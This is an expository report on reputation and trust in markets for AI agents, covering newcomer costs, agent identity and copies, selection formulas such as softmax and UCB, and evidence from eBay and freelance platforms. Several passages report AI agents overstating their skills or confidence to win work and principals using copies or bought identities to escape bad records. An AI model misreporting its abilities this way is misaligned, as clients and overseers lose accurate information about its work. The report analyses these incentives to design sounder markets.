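When α is 0.1, the average player stays for ten periods and established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. At any moment 9% of players are established players facing a newcomer, so about 5.3% of all players are cheating a newcomer. Each such act reduces the pair's total by 1, so the community loses 5.3% of what full cooperation would produce. In general, the loss is α/(2 − α), which is greater where many participants are new.

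Friedman and Resnick then proved that no convention does noticeably better in a large population where mistakes happen. Established players must do better than newcomers by enough to make a name worth keeping, and the least wasteful way to create this gap is to pass value from newcomers to established players. Collecting dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would make little difference, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake almost every period.

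Friedman and Resnick conclude from the proof that limiting newcomers to tiny jobs during probation is less efficient than dues, because working at a discount transfers value to clients instead of reducing the total value produced. Such limits may still be worthwhile in agent markets because they cap what a client can lose on one hire, a risk the model leaves out.

*Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that few new freelancers lower their initial wages to make up for having no reputation. The workers surveyed were unsure of their own ability and believed that employers see a low wage as a sign of low quality. A principal can program an agent to bid low, but clients may see its low price as a sign of low quality too.

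An entry fee can replace dues without waste, since the money only changes hands, but it fails when players differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich players do. With α at 0.1, the fee must be about 111 units to deter a rich player from cheating. A poor player can earn only about 10 units in the whole game, so it does not join.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one for each market. Players cooperate with anyone who holds such an identifier until that person cheats, and distrust everybody else. Newcomers then no longer have to earn trust first, because a known cheat cannot pose as a newcomer, and almost full cooperation returns. The holder can remain anonymous because the intermediary uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature. It confirms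 that the person has not had an identifier before, then signs the new one without seeing it. A person can still get a second identifier by borrowing somebody else's real identity.

For AI agents, the limit of one identifier would have to apply to each principal, because a principal can create any number of agents. A company with fifty honest agents would then have to let them share one record, or persuade the intermediary that it needs fifty identifiers. The Agent Name Service is less private. According to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), the Linux Foundation launched it on 10 November 2026 to help trace agents to the people behind them.

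### What a first rating is worth

According to the dues argument, a market may have to treat newcomers badly. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, measured how much good work is lost as a result by hiring people at random on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work, and rating them.

Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job, and 3,767 applied, asking for $3 an hour or less. Pallais randomly chose 952 of them to hire and left the other 2,815 as a control group. Everyone who did the work received a public rating from one to five, based on measured performance and scaled to match the site's usual ratings. Half of those hired could receive only a brief, uninformative comment. The other half received a detailed comment about their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four.

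Among workers who had never had a job on the site, 12% of the control group found work in the next two months, compared with 30% of those Pallais hired and gave a brief comment. Average earnings in that time, excluding Pallais's own job, were about $10 in the control group and $27 in the hired group. Experienced workers did not gain significantly from another rating with a brief comment. A detailed comment raised their average earnings to $187, compared with $101 for a brief one, but it added little for beginners.

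The timing suggests that the ratings helped the workers get more jobs. While they were doing the first job, other employers could see that they had been hired, but they began to win more work only in the week after their ratings appeared. Ratings could also hurt workers. Those whose detailed comment revealed a missed deadline earned $35 less on average than similar workers with a brief comment.

Pallais spent $16.64 per worker hired. Across all those hired, earnings rose by about $20 in two months and $66 in six. The employer paid for information about the worker, but the worker and later employers received most of the benefit, so ordinary employers try out too few beginners. A worker on oDesk could not repay the employer by accepting a negative wage.

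The hired workers might have gained partly by taking work from others. To check this, Pallais compared job categories that the experiment affected more and less, and estimated that the market gained 950 hours of work a week, nearly as much as the 1,010 extra hours that the hired workers put in. Even on the most cautious assumptions, the benefits over six months exceeded the costs by more than $2,700. The market-wide estimate is weaker than the results for individual workers, because the categories affected most were not chosen at random.

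An open agent market has the same problem but has no one like Pallais to pay for first ratings. A principal could pay clients to try its new agent, but other clients could not tell this apart from buying good ratings. A fund that subsidised first jobs would attract principals who registered new agents to collect the subsidy.

Sponsorship may be easier to sustain because the sponsor can take a share of the newcomer's earnings. Agencies on oDesk worked this way. Pallais cites a study by Stanton and Thomas, who found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job, but that this advantage disappeared once employers had seen feedback on the member's own work.

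### What the score belongs to

A human freelancer with a good record is still the same person a month later, but an agent's name can stay the same while its owner, model or memory changes, and several copies can work under that name at once.

Xiong and colleagues note that an identity in an ERC-8004 registry is a portable token. Its holder can transfer it to somebody else, and the ratings stay with the token. A principal who wants to cheat could therefore buy a respected identity instead of earning one, and would profit from a $500 fraud as long as the identity cost less than $500.

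Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which markets for names also have a benefit. In one of his models, owners who can sell their names privately when they leave have a reason to behave well until the end. In another, more skilled owners sell names to less skilled ones, so a good name becomes a weaker sign of skill but keeps some value.

If a market wiped the record whenever a token changed hands, sellers would instead hand over the secret key that controls the token, which leaves no trace on the blockchain. The rule would also penalise harmless transfers, such as when platforms register identities in bulk and pass them to their users.

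Replacing the model behind an agent leaves even less trace. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, a developer objected that neither A2A nor the registry standard includes the model in an agent's signature, although changing the model can greatly change how the agent behaves. The reply was that a service should have someone verify the model if it depends on a particular one, and that reputation is enough otherwise.

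*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) cites an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which agents kept their stored memory but changed models. When the memory consisted of compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced which. Memory in a fixed format transferred reliably.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour while its model stays the same. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent collected memories while working under an altered description of its own character, and restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour. A version number that covers only the model and the instructions would not have reflected this change.

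*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as replaceable. This suits an owner who wants an assistant to remember unfinished work. A client about to hire the agent needs a different definition, because it needs to know whether the agent's past results predict its next one.

If every copy of a well-rated agent inherits its score under a separate name, a principal can cheat with one copy and keep the reputation of the rest. Copies that inherit a score should therefore also share each other's bad ratings. *Anduin* describes the opposite problem, in which different agents use one payment address and the system mixes up their records. It suggests giving each agent its own key, which makes the scores more accurate but an agent easier to abandon after a fraud.

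### When old evidence should expire

Ratings contain evidence about skill, such as whether the translations were correct, and about conduct, such as whether the principal delivered what clients had paid for. A change may affect only one of them.

| Change | Old evidence about skill | Old evidence about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same principal | weaker until new results arrive | still valid |
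| New principal, same software | valid while the software stays the same | no longer valid |
| New copy, same principal | valid at first, weaker as memories diverge | still valid, and shared by all copies |

Mittal proposes deleting all test results about an agent's skill after each update. Doing the same with ratings would be excessive, since a principal would then postpone improvements. A market can instead give old results less weight, which keeps the score about the same but lets new results change it more. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 90 of 100 tasks, so that its average estimate under the formula above is 0.89. If the market counts each old result as a fifth of a result after a change of model, the estimate falls only to 0.86. Five failures in a row would then lower it to 0.70, compared with 0.85 if the old results had kept their full weight.

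This discount must not apply to bad records. An agent with 20 successes in 100 tasks starts at 0.21 and could climb to 0.41 by announcing three new versions in a row, without doing any work. Version changes would then allow whitewashing without even the cost of a new name. The rule for new identities must therefore cover new versions too, so that a change may make a good score less certain but may not raise a bad one. An agent that has improved must prove it with new results or a fresh test, at its principal's expense.

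## Choosing an agent for a task

A client may have to choose between a specialist with a mediocre record, a reliable agent whose skills fit less well, and a newcomer with no record at all. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for this choice, and a program on a blockchain calculates it for every candidate.

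### A score made of three parts

The formula adds up how well an agent's skills fit the task and how good its record is, and subtracts something if the agent is busy:

score = w₁ × tag match + w₂ × reputation − w₃ × load

The tag match is the agent's average weight on the tags the task needs. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and load is the number of tasks the agent has not yet finished. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

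Suppose the importer's contract needs the tags "legal-translation" and "portuguese", and the weights are 1, 1 and 0.1. Agent A has 0.9 and 0.8 on the two tags, so its tag match is 0.85. Agent B fits less well but has an excellent record. Agent C is new and declares 1.0 on both tags.

| Agent | Tag match | Reputation | Load | Score | e to the power of the score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
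| A | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.25 | 3.49 | 28% |
| B | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.55 | 4.71 | 37% |
| C | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 4.48 | 35% |

The last two columns show the softmax, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, here 12.68. The probabilities add up to 100%, and a higher score always gives a higher probability.

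The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. B leads C by 0.05, so B is about 5% more likely to get the job. The size of the weights therefore determines how strongly the softmax favours the leader. If the weights were 10, 10 and 1, the agents would rank in the same order, but the chances for A, B and C would be 3%, 60% and 37%.

With small weights and many candidates, the softmax comes close to choosing at random. If nineteen agents score 1.0 and one scores 2.0, the highest-scoring agent gets the task only 12.5% of the time.

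Because the formula adds reputation to tag match, a good reputation can also make up for missing skills. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 for captioning photographs and no translation skills scores 0.9, while a translator with a tag match of 0.5 and a reputation of 0.3 scores only 0.8. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) avoids this by multiplying reputation by tag match, so that a good record counts only as far as the skills fit. But it measures the match by cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between an agent's skills and ignores their level. An agent with a weight of 0.1 on both required tags and no other skills would get a perfect match.

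### Whether overstating pays

C's true weights might be 0.9 for Portuguese and 0.1 for legal translation, an average of 0.5. If it had declared them honestly, its score would have been 1.0 and its chance of being chosen about 25% instead of 35%.

Qi and colleagues nevertheless write that agents have "no rational incentive to overstate their abilities". They base this on a second formula, for what an agent can expect to gain from a task:

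gain = chance of selection × reward − cost of load − cost of mismatch

To find the mismatch, the system treats an agent as having a skill if the weight for that skill is at least 0.4. It then multiplies the number of tags on which the agent and the task differ by a fixed penalty. An agent that lacks the skills a task needs therefore has a lower expected gain from it.

But the system relies on what the agent declares about these skills, at least until it has results to correct them. Suppose the job pays $20 and each mismatched tag costs $1. If C is honest, it has a 25% chance of getting the job and expects $5 minus $1, or about $4. If it falsely declares both tags, its chance rises to 35% and it avoids the mismatch cost, so it expects about $7.

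Perhaps the mismatch cost should depend on an agent's real skills, since an agent that struggles with a task spends more on it. Even then, C would gain by overstating its skills in the example, because it would bear the $1 cost whether it lied or not, and the lie would bring it about $6 instead of $4. The formula also doesn't make the reward depend on doing the work well.

An agent that lies about its skills does best by claiming exactly the tags that the task needs. The mismatch in the formula also includes skills that the agent claims but the task doesn't need, so an agent that claims all ten skills in the system is penalised for the eight that a two-tag task doesn't use. This discourages overclaiming, but it penalises an honest generalist just as much.

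The program in the same system also rejects any agent whose registered tags do not cover everything the task requires. This strengthens the temptation, because an honest C would have no tag for legal translation, so the program would reject it.

The system can therefore enforce honesty only after the task, by lowering the reputation and tag weights of an agent that did badly. This works only if the agent's provider benefits from keeping the same name, and a provider that can easily re-register under a new one may not.

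Language models overstate their confidence when selection depends on what they report. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence under different payment rules. When the highest reports won the work, a proper scoring rule, which pays an agent most on average for reporting what it believes, reduced the inflation but did not remove it, because the gain from selection competed with the payment for accuracy. In a replay that held beliefs fixed, selections under one such rule matched those based on honest reports on only 2.5% of queries. Selections under a payment rule designed to make honesty worthwhile despite the competition matched on every query, but that rule requires someone to audit the results.

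### A simulation without dishonest agents

Qi and colleagues tested their system on 20 agents built on the older model GPT-4. In each of 50 rounds, the agents could bid for five household tasks, such as putting a mug on a table and turning off the lights, and each task needed two to four skills. Every agent started with a reputation of 0.5. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last, and the average work quality rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

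These results say little about reputation, because of how the simulation decided whether a task succeeded. It drew each outcome at random, with this probability:

chance of success = base rate × tag match × (1 − penalty × load)

Tag match and load are also two of the three parts of the selection score, so choosing agents with a high match and a low load was bound to raise the success rate. An agent's reputation had no effect on whether it succeeded. Qi and colleagues report no run with a different selection rule, so there is nothing to compare the 94% with.

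The simulation also based an agent's skill on its recorded tag weights, which the system raises after good results. A lucky agent could therefore become more skilled in the simulation without any change to GPT-4. An agent that overstated its skills at the start would also have succeeded more often. The experiment could not have shown the harm of overstating skills, because it used the same number for declared skill and real skill.

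Bidding fell from 92% of the available tasks in the first round to 55% by round 40. The agents bid only when the formula gave them a positive expected gain. None of them was dishonest, and the framework assumes cooperative behaviour, according to the paper's conclusion, so the fall is not evidence that dishonest agents learned to bid less.

The reputations hardly moved, ending between 0.429 and 0.558. Their average of 0.488 was slightly below where they began, although the average quality of the work was 0.82. With a reputation weight of 1, this gap of 0.129 makes one agent at most 14% more likely to be chosen than another. With the example's load weight of 0.1, two unfinished tasks would more than cancel the best agent's advantage.

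In a worked case in the same paper, three agents with reputations of 0.76, 0.84 and 0.72 share the job of sorting a grocery list and emailing it in round 31. Yet Qi and colleagues write that no agent passed 0.8 in the simulation, so the case probably comes from another run or is only an illustration. The figures for tag match also disagree. They rise from 0.78 to 0.89 in the paper's table, but only from about 0.69 to 0.77 in its text.

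Kumal and colleagues provide a better test of what reputation adds. They ran 19 agents through 150 rounds of tasks, five times for each version of their system. Selecting agents by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 90.4%. This gain of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than the typical spread between runs, about 2 points. The full system, with further rules for workload, pay and abnormal behaviour, reached 93.3%.

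The experiment also included three malicious agents, which corrupted between 60% and 100% of their work from round 30 onwards. These agents received 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds, close to the 13.6% that three agents out of 22 would get by chance. The softmax could do little to steer tasks away from them. The weights in this system add up to 1, so the best possible candidate is at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. A separate rule that expels agents after repeated bad results removed all three by round 50.

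### How the leader takes all the work

A client could instead give every task to the agent with the highest score. Qi and colleagues' algorithm and grocery example in effect do this, because they assign each task to the agent with the highest softmax probability, and the softmax never changes the order of the scores. Qi and colleagues nevertheless write that their softmax leaves room for exploration, meaning trials of agents whose ability is still uncertain.

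In the three-agent example, B gets every task as long as it finishes each one before the next arrives. The cold start problem then holds back A as well as the newcomer, since neither gets any new ratings. Only the load term can send work to another agent. If B still has one task open, its score falls to 1.45 and the next task goes to C. In an open market, a client may not be able to see how busy B is, because B can also take work elsewhere.

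Concentration gets worse when many clients read the same scores and choose in the same way. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 language-model agents each hired one of 20 carriers every day for thirty days. On the first day, with the same set of carriers in each test, agents built on GPT models sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to one carrier. Agents built on Claude and Gemini also chose that carrier most often.

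Carriers without ratings still got some work. Each carrier could move only a limited tonnage per day, so the favourite turned down most requests, which then went to the client's second or third choice. Carriers that turned work away raised their prices, and some clients then tried cheap carriers with no ratings. Within thirty days, those carriers' ratings had come close to their true reliability.

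Ezaki and colleagues tried several ways to spread the work further. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the clients' surplus. Neither mixing clients built on different models nor shuffling the list had a clear effect. Shorter lists helped with two of the three model families, because concentration rose steeply once each client saw more than about ten candidates.

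An AI provider may not have a truck's limited capacity, because it can run many copies of itself at once. B might therefore accept every contract in the market without slowing down or raising its price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) varied how many jobs an agent could do at once in a simulated labour market, and found that a higher limit let the agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share.

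The effect was strongest when all jobs needed the same skill. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. This supports separate scores for separate skills, because an agent can then lead in Portuguese contracts without also winning all the photo-captioning jobs. Separate scores do not help two agents that compete for the same work.

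### Giving little-tried agents a chance

Some concentration is desirable, since clients should use the best agent. But a client that always picks the agent with the highest success rate so far may settle on the wrong one. Suppose it tries two agents once each, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 40% of the time. With a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, the better agent fails and the worse one succeeds. The client then records a success rate of 0% for the better agent and 100% for the worse one. The worse agent's rate will never fall to zero, however often it fails later, so the client never returns to the better one.

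Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, prove more generally that the losses from always picking the leader can keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks. A common remedy is upper-confidence-bound selection, or UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's success rate:

UCB score = success rate + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of tasks given out so far, n is the number this agent has received, and c sets the size of the bonus. The client tries every agent once, then always picks the one with the highest UCB score. The following example shows the three translators after a hundred tasks, with c set to 1.

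| Agent | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| B | 70 | 63 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.16 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.56 |

C gets the next task, although its success rate is no better than A's, because five tasks are too few to judge it. If C fails three times in a row, its success rate drops to 0.38 and its bonus to 0.76, for a total of 1.14, and the work goes back to B. B's bonus shrinks with every task it does while C's slowly grows, so C gets another trial after about ten more tasks for B. An agent with an unlucky start can therefore recover, but the client also keeps giving occasional tasks to agents that really are bad.

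A language model might not run these trials unless a program forces it to. Choi and colleagues had three older models, including GPT-5, repeatedly choose one of two agents to answer arithmetic questions. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models saw both agents' records, and their instructions reminded them that an agent with few attempts might deserve another look. In most runs, the models still settled on one agent within a few rounds, and it was often the worse one.

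In a follow-up with two agents whose success rates were 60% and 40%, Choi and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, different amounts of help. They counted the runs in which it chose the worse agent for most of the last ten questions.

| Help given to the model | Runs that ended with the worse agent |
|---|---|
| the records and a reminder to explore | 50% |
| the UCB formula as well | 23.3% |
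| UCB scores already worked out | 0% |

The model could follow the scores but could not reliably calculate them. A larger model is better at arithmetic, but that may not be enough to make it choose well. In another test, agents could consult one another on hard science questions, and GPT-5 chose the same small Qwen model in 294 of 297 cases. A client agent would do better to use ordinary code for the calculation.

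Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) use an upper confidence bound (UCB) method in *DRF* to choose agents by reputation and price. They tested it with teams of 6, 12 and 18 agents, 30% of which were told to answer badly. With 18 agents, the system solved 92.9% of programming problems, compared with 88.3% for the best of three rival systems. The systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much UCB contributed.

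The bonus can also outweigh reputation over a short run. If 18 agents fill three places in each of thirty rounds, each works five times on average. Under Lou and colleagues' settings, the bonus after five tasks is 1.34, more than the whole range of reputation from 0 to 1, so selection would largely amount to taking turns. The printed formula also adds an agent's price to its score, which would favour expensive agents. Since the system's costs were lower than its rivals', the plus sign is probably a misprint.

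An open market creates a further difficulty for UCB, which suits a chooser that assigns many tasks and benefits from what it learns. The importer has only one contract, so, like the employers in Pallais's study, it does better by hiring B and letting others try C.

A principal can also collect the bonus many times. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under the standard form of UCB a participant always gains by registering another set of copies, whatever the others do, because every new entry receives its own trials. If C's principal registers fifty Sybil identities, the client gives each a first task. The softmax has the same weakness. In the original example, a second copy of C would raise its principal's chance of getting the task from 35% to 52%.

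Shin and colleagues remove the gain from registering copies by having the client choose in two steps. The client first applies UCB to the principals, using the combined record of everything each one has registered, and then to the chosen principal's agents, so fifty copies share one bonus. Picking a principal at random would also remove the gain, but it would send as much work to bad principals as to good ones. Both methods require the client to know which agents belong to the same principal, which a registry that lets anyone create identities freely does not show.

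## What human marketplaces show about collecting honest ratings

A reputation score guides a client well only if earlier clients reported honestly. Agent markets are too new to show how often that happens, but people have rated each other on eBay since 1996, and economists have long studied how reliable those ratings are.

### What a good record is worth

After an eBay sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. The site showed the seller's net score next to every item. This was the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. The buyer normally paid first and had to trust the seller to send the goods.

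Sellers with high scores often get better prices, but they may also write better listings, answer questions faster or stock better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) removed these differences by having one person sell under several names. The seller was John Swanson, a co-author and dealer in old postcards, whose net score was above 2,000 with a single negative. He opened seven new identities with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and listed the other under a new name two weeks earlier or later. Both listings had the same starting price and information, but the different dates and layouts were meant to keep bidders from noticing the experiment.

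The analysis excludes two pairs with mismatched starting prices, which leaves 198. Swanson sold 63% of the lots listed under his own name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or $1.23 on a typical $14.99 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 19%. Old customers may also account for part of the premium. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on lots under his own name and 11% on the others, counting each lot separately. The new names collected up to 17 positive ratings each, but this short good record brought no measurable benefit.

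In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and gave them one or two negative ratings. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs for sale. Buyers bought 14 lots from the names with negatives and 16 from the clean ones, and the clean names did not get higher prices. The sample is small, but older eBay data suggests that buyers had good reason to care about negative ratings. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a complaint (a neutral or negative rating) if the seller had none before, compared with 2.5% if the seller had one.

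The researchers' main guess is that few buyers clicked through to the details. A seller with 12 positives and one negative showed a score of 11, which looks like any other beginner's score. They cite an early version of a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which the percentage of negatives affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Agents can easily read every rating, so they may penalise an early failure more than eBay's buyers did.

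Established sellers did suffer from a bad rating. Cabral and Hortacsu (*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, 2010) tracked individual eBay sellers and found that weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negatives arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with lower scores were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negatives than their lifetime average. The study was observational, so some sellers may have received negatives and lost sales because they had already stopped trying.

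The 2004 draft of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* suggests that some sellers who leave may return under a new identity. It also describes how users could build a record cheaply by buying things. eBay added the ratings a user earned as a buyer to those earned as a seller, so someone could collect praise for paying promptly and then start selling.

### Buyers who say nothing

eBay ratings overstated how satisfied buyers were. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the median seller had 100% positive ratings and that a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. But Dellarocas and Wood (2008) estimated, from the pattern of missing ratings, that about 21% of eBay transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied.

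Many of these buyers did not leave a rating. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) point out in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers are less willing to rate after a bad experience than after a good one, and that nobody has established how many sales it takes for ratings to reveal what a seller is like.

Nosko and Tadelis therefore treated silence as evidence. Their measure, the "effective percent positive", divides a seller's positive ratings by all its sales instead of by its ratings. Here is how it works for two invented sellers:

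| Seller | Sales | Positive | Negative | No rating | Usual percentage | Effective percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 97.6% | 80% |
| E | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 100% | 45% |

E scores higher on the usual percentage, but D scores far higher on the effective percentage. To test whether the effective percentage reflected seller quality, Nosko and Tadelis ran an experiment in which eBay moved sellers with high effective percentages up the search results for some buyers. Those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

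Silence is still ambiguous. A buyer may forget to leave a rating, or may not bother for a $3 purchase, so sellers of cheap goods could look worse than they are. Sellers who learn that silence counts against them may also pester every customer for a rating. Counting silence against sellers requires a reliable count of sales, which eBay has because every sale goes through its site.

### Retaliation and blind ratings

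Some buyers stay silent about bad transactions because they fear retaliation. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers could rate each other and the site published each rating immediately. If a buyer complained first, the seller could see the complaint and respond with one against the buyer.

About 70% of buyers and sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both sides would have rated in 49% of transactions, but both did so in 64%. The two ratings were also more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

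Sellers also answered complaints quickly. They took a median of 0.77 days to return a negative rating, compared with 2.98 days to respond to a positive one. When both sides complained, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited until the seller had left a positive rating and could no longer retaliate.

Sellers could also use retaliation to get negative ratings removed, because eBay let two traders withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement. A seller who answered a negative rating with another gave the buyer a reason to agree. But reciprocity also helped get successful sales onto the record, because many sellers sent a positive rating and asked for one in return.

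Bolton and colleagues looked for markets that had already tried to stop retaliation. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, kept all ratings hidden for 21 days after a sale. Buyers there rated 71% of transactions, close to the 75% in the United States. But 18.7% of the Brazilian buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% in the United States. Brazilian buyers may have had more to complain about, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

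RentACoder, a market for freelance programming, allows a cleaner comparison because it changed its own rule on when ratings are revealed. From May 2005, it showed them only after both sides had rated or two weeks had passed. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings.

Bolton and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 192 students to test whether better ratings lead to better trade. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item. The winner paid, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. The buyer and seller could each pay a small fee to rate the other. One version of the market had open ratings like eBay's, and another had blind ones. A third kept the open ratings but let the buyer add a rating of quality that the seller could not see before rating the buyer.

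| | Open | Blind | Open, plus a one-way quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' open or blind ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Total gains from trade, compared with open ratings | | 16% higher, not statistically significant | 27% higher |

Buyers in all three versions rated very poor quality harshly, but those with open ratings were more lenient when quality was between about 40% and 99%. Sellers delivered better quality when buyers could add the one-way rating, and eBay adopted that design in 2007. Because the laboratory experiment transferred every payment automatically, it had no dishonest buyers and could not show what sellers lose when they cannot warn each other about them.

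Saeedi observed an improvement in the overall quality of the marketplace after a rule change aimed at sellers who retaliated against negative ratings.

### How ratings rise until they mean little

Hiding ratings until both sides have rated does not make raters frank. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes a large online labour market that already hid ratings this way, but employers still gave more top marks every year. The share of workers who received five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

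Private ratings suggest that the rise in public ratings did not happen simply because workers improved. For ten months, the platform asked employers for a private rating as well as the public one, and showed the private rating to nobody else. Average private ratings fell over that period while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. Employers almost never rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

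The comments employers wrote with their star ratings cover a much longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early comments to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, and they attribute more than half of the six-year increase to falling standards. They also found that employers gave more stars in later years when they wrote the same common sentences.

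Their explanation starts with the consequences of a bad rating for the employer who gives it. A worker cannot retaliate with a bad rating after seeing the employer's, but can still complain, speak ill of the employer or refuse to help later. In the platform's surveys, some employers feared retaliation and others did not want to hurt the worker. So they inflate their ratings, and the average rises. A rating that used to be ordinary then falls below average and harms the worker more, which makes the next employer more reluctant to give it. In the researchers' mathematical model, the only stable outcome is that every worker receives a good rating, regardless of the quality of their work.

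After the ten months, the platform in effect tested this theory by starting to show the private ratings to future employers. It combined them in batches so that a worker normally couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings started to climb at once, while the tone of the written comments stayed about the same. At that pace, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years. Anonymity was evidently not enough to keep ratings honest, because employers still knew that a bad rating would harm the worker. The journal version, *Reputation inflation* (2022), concludes a little more cautiously that ratings *can* lose their effectiveness over time.

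Goodwill towards the person rated does not fully explain agents' behaviour, but a low rating can do harm regardless of the rater's feelings. If clients refuse any provider rated below 95, a rating of 90 is a severe punishment, whoever gives it.

### Fake reviews

Ratings can mislead because honest raters leave things out and because dishonest ones report sales that never happened. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found a way to detect fake reviews without identifying individual fakes. They compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. If hotels were reviewing themselves and their rivals, the same hotel's reviews should differ between the two sites, particularly where hotels had the most to gain from faking. As predicted, independent hotels with small owners, which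 have the strongest incentive, had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and their neighbours had more negative ones.

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, which made up about 16% of restaurant reviews in its Boston data. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and they attracted more suspicious negative reviews as competition increased. Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so the filtered reviews are only a proxy for fraud, but businesses that Yelp caught buying reviews in a sting operation fitted the same pattern.

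Sellers can also evade a rule that only customers may rate. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got the money back from the seller, so Amazon saw a real purchase. Ratings and sales rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. The researchers conclude that most of the products were poor and that few sellers were buying reviews just to help a good new product get started.

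Language models can now write fake reviews without a human author. Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, asked people to tell real product reviews from generated ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. Filtering reviews by wording alone is therefore a weak defence, and a marketplace has to check who posted a review and whether they bought the product.

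Regulators have responded by acting against companies. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, including those written by a language model. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies. That same month it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool had let users generate reviews from very little information. In Britain, Amazon promised the competition regulator in June 2025 that it would detect fake reviews better and punish the sellers and reviewers behind them. Enforcement of this kind requires a company to fine or an account holder to ban. In an open agent registry, investigators may find only a blockchain address created a minute earlier.

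### What changes when the raters are agents

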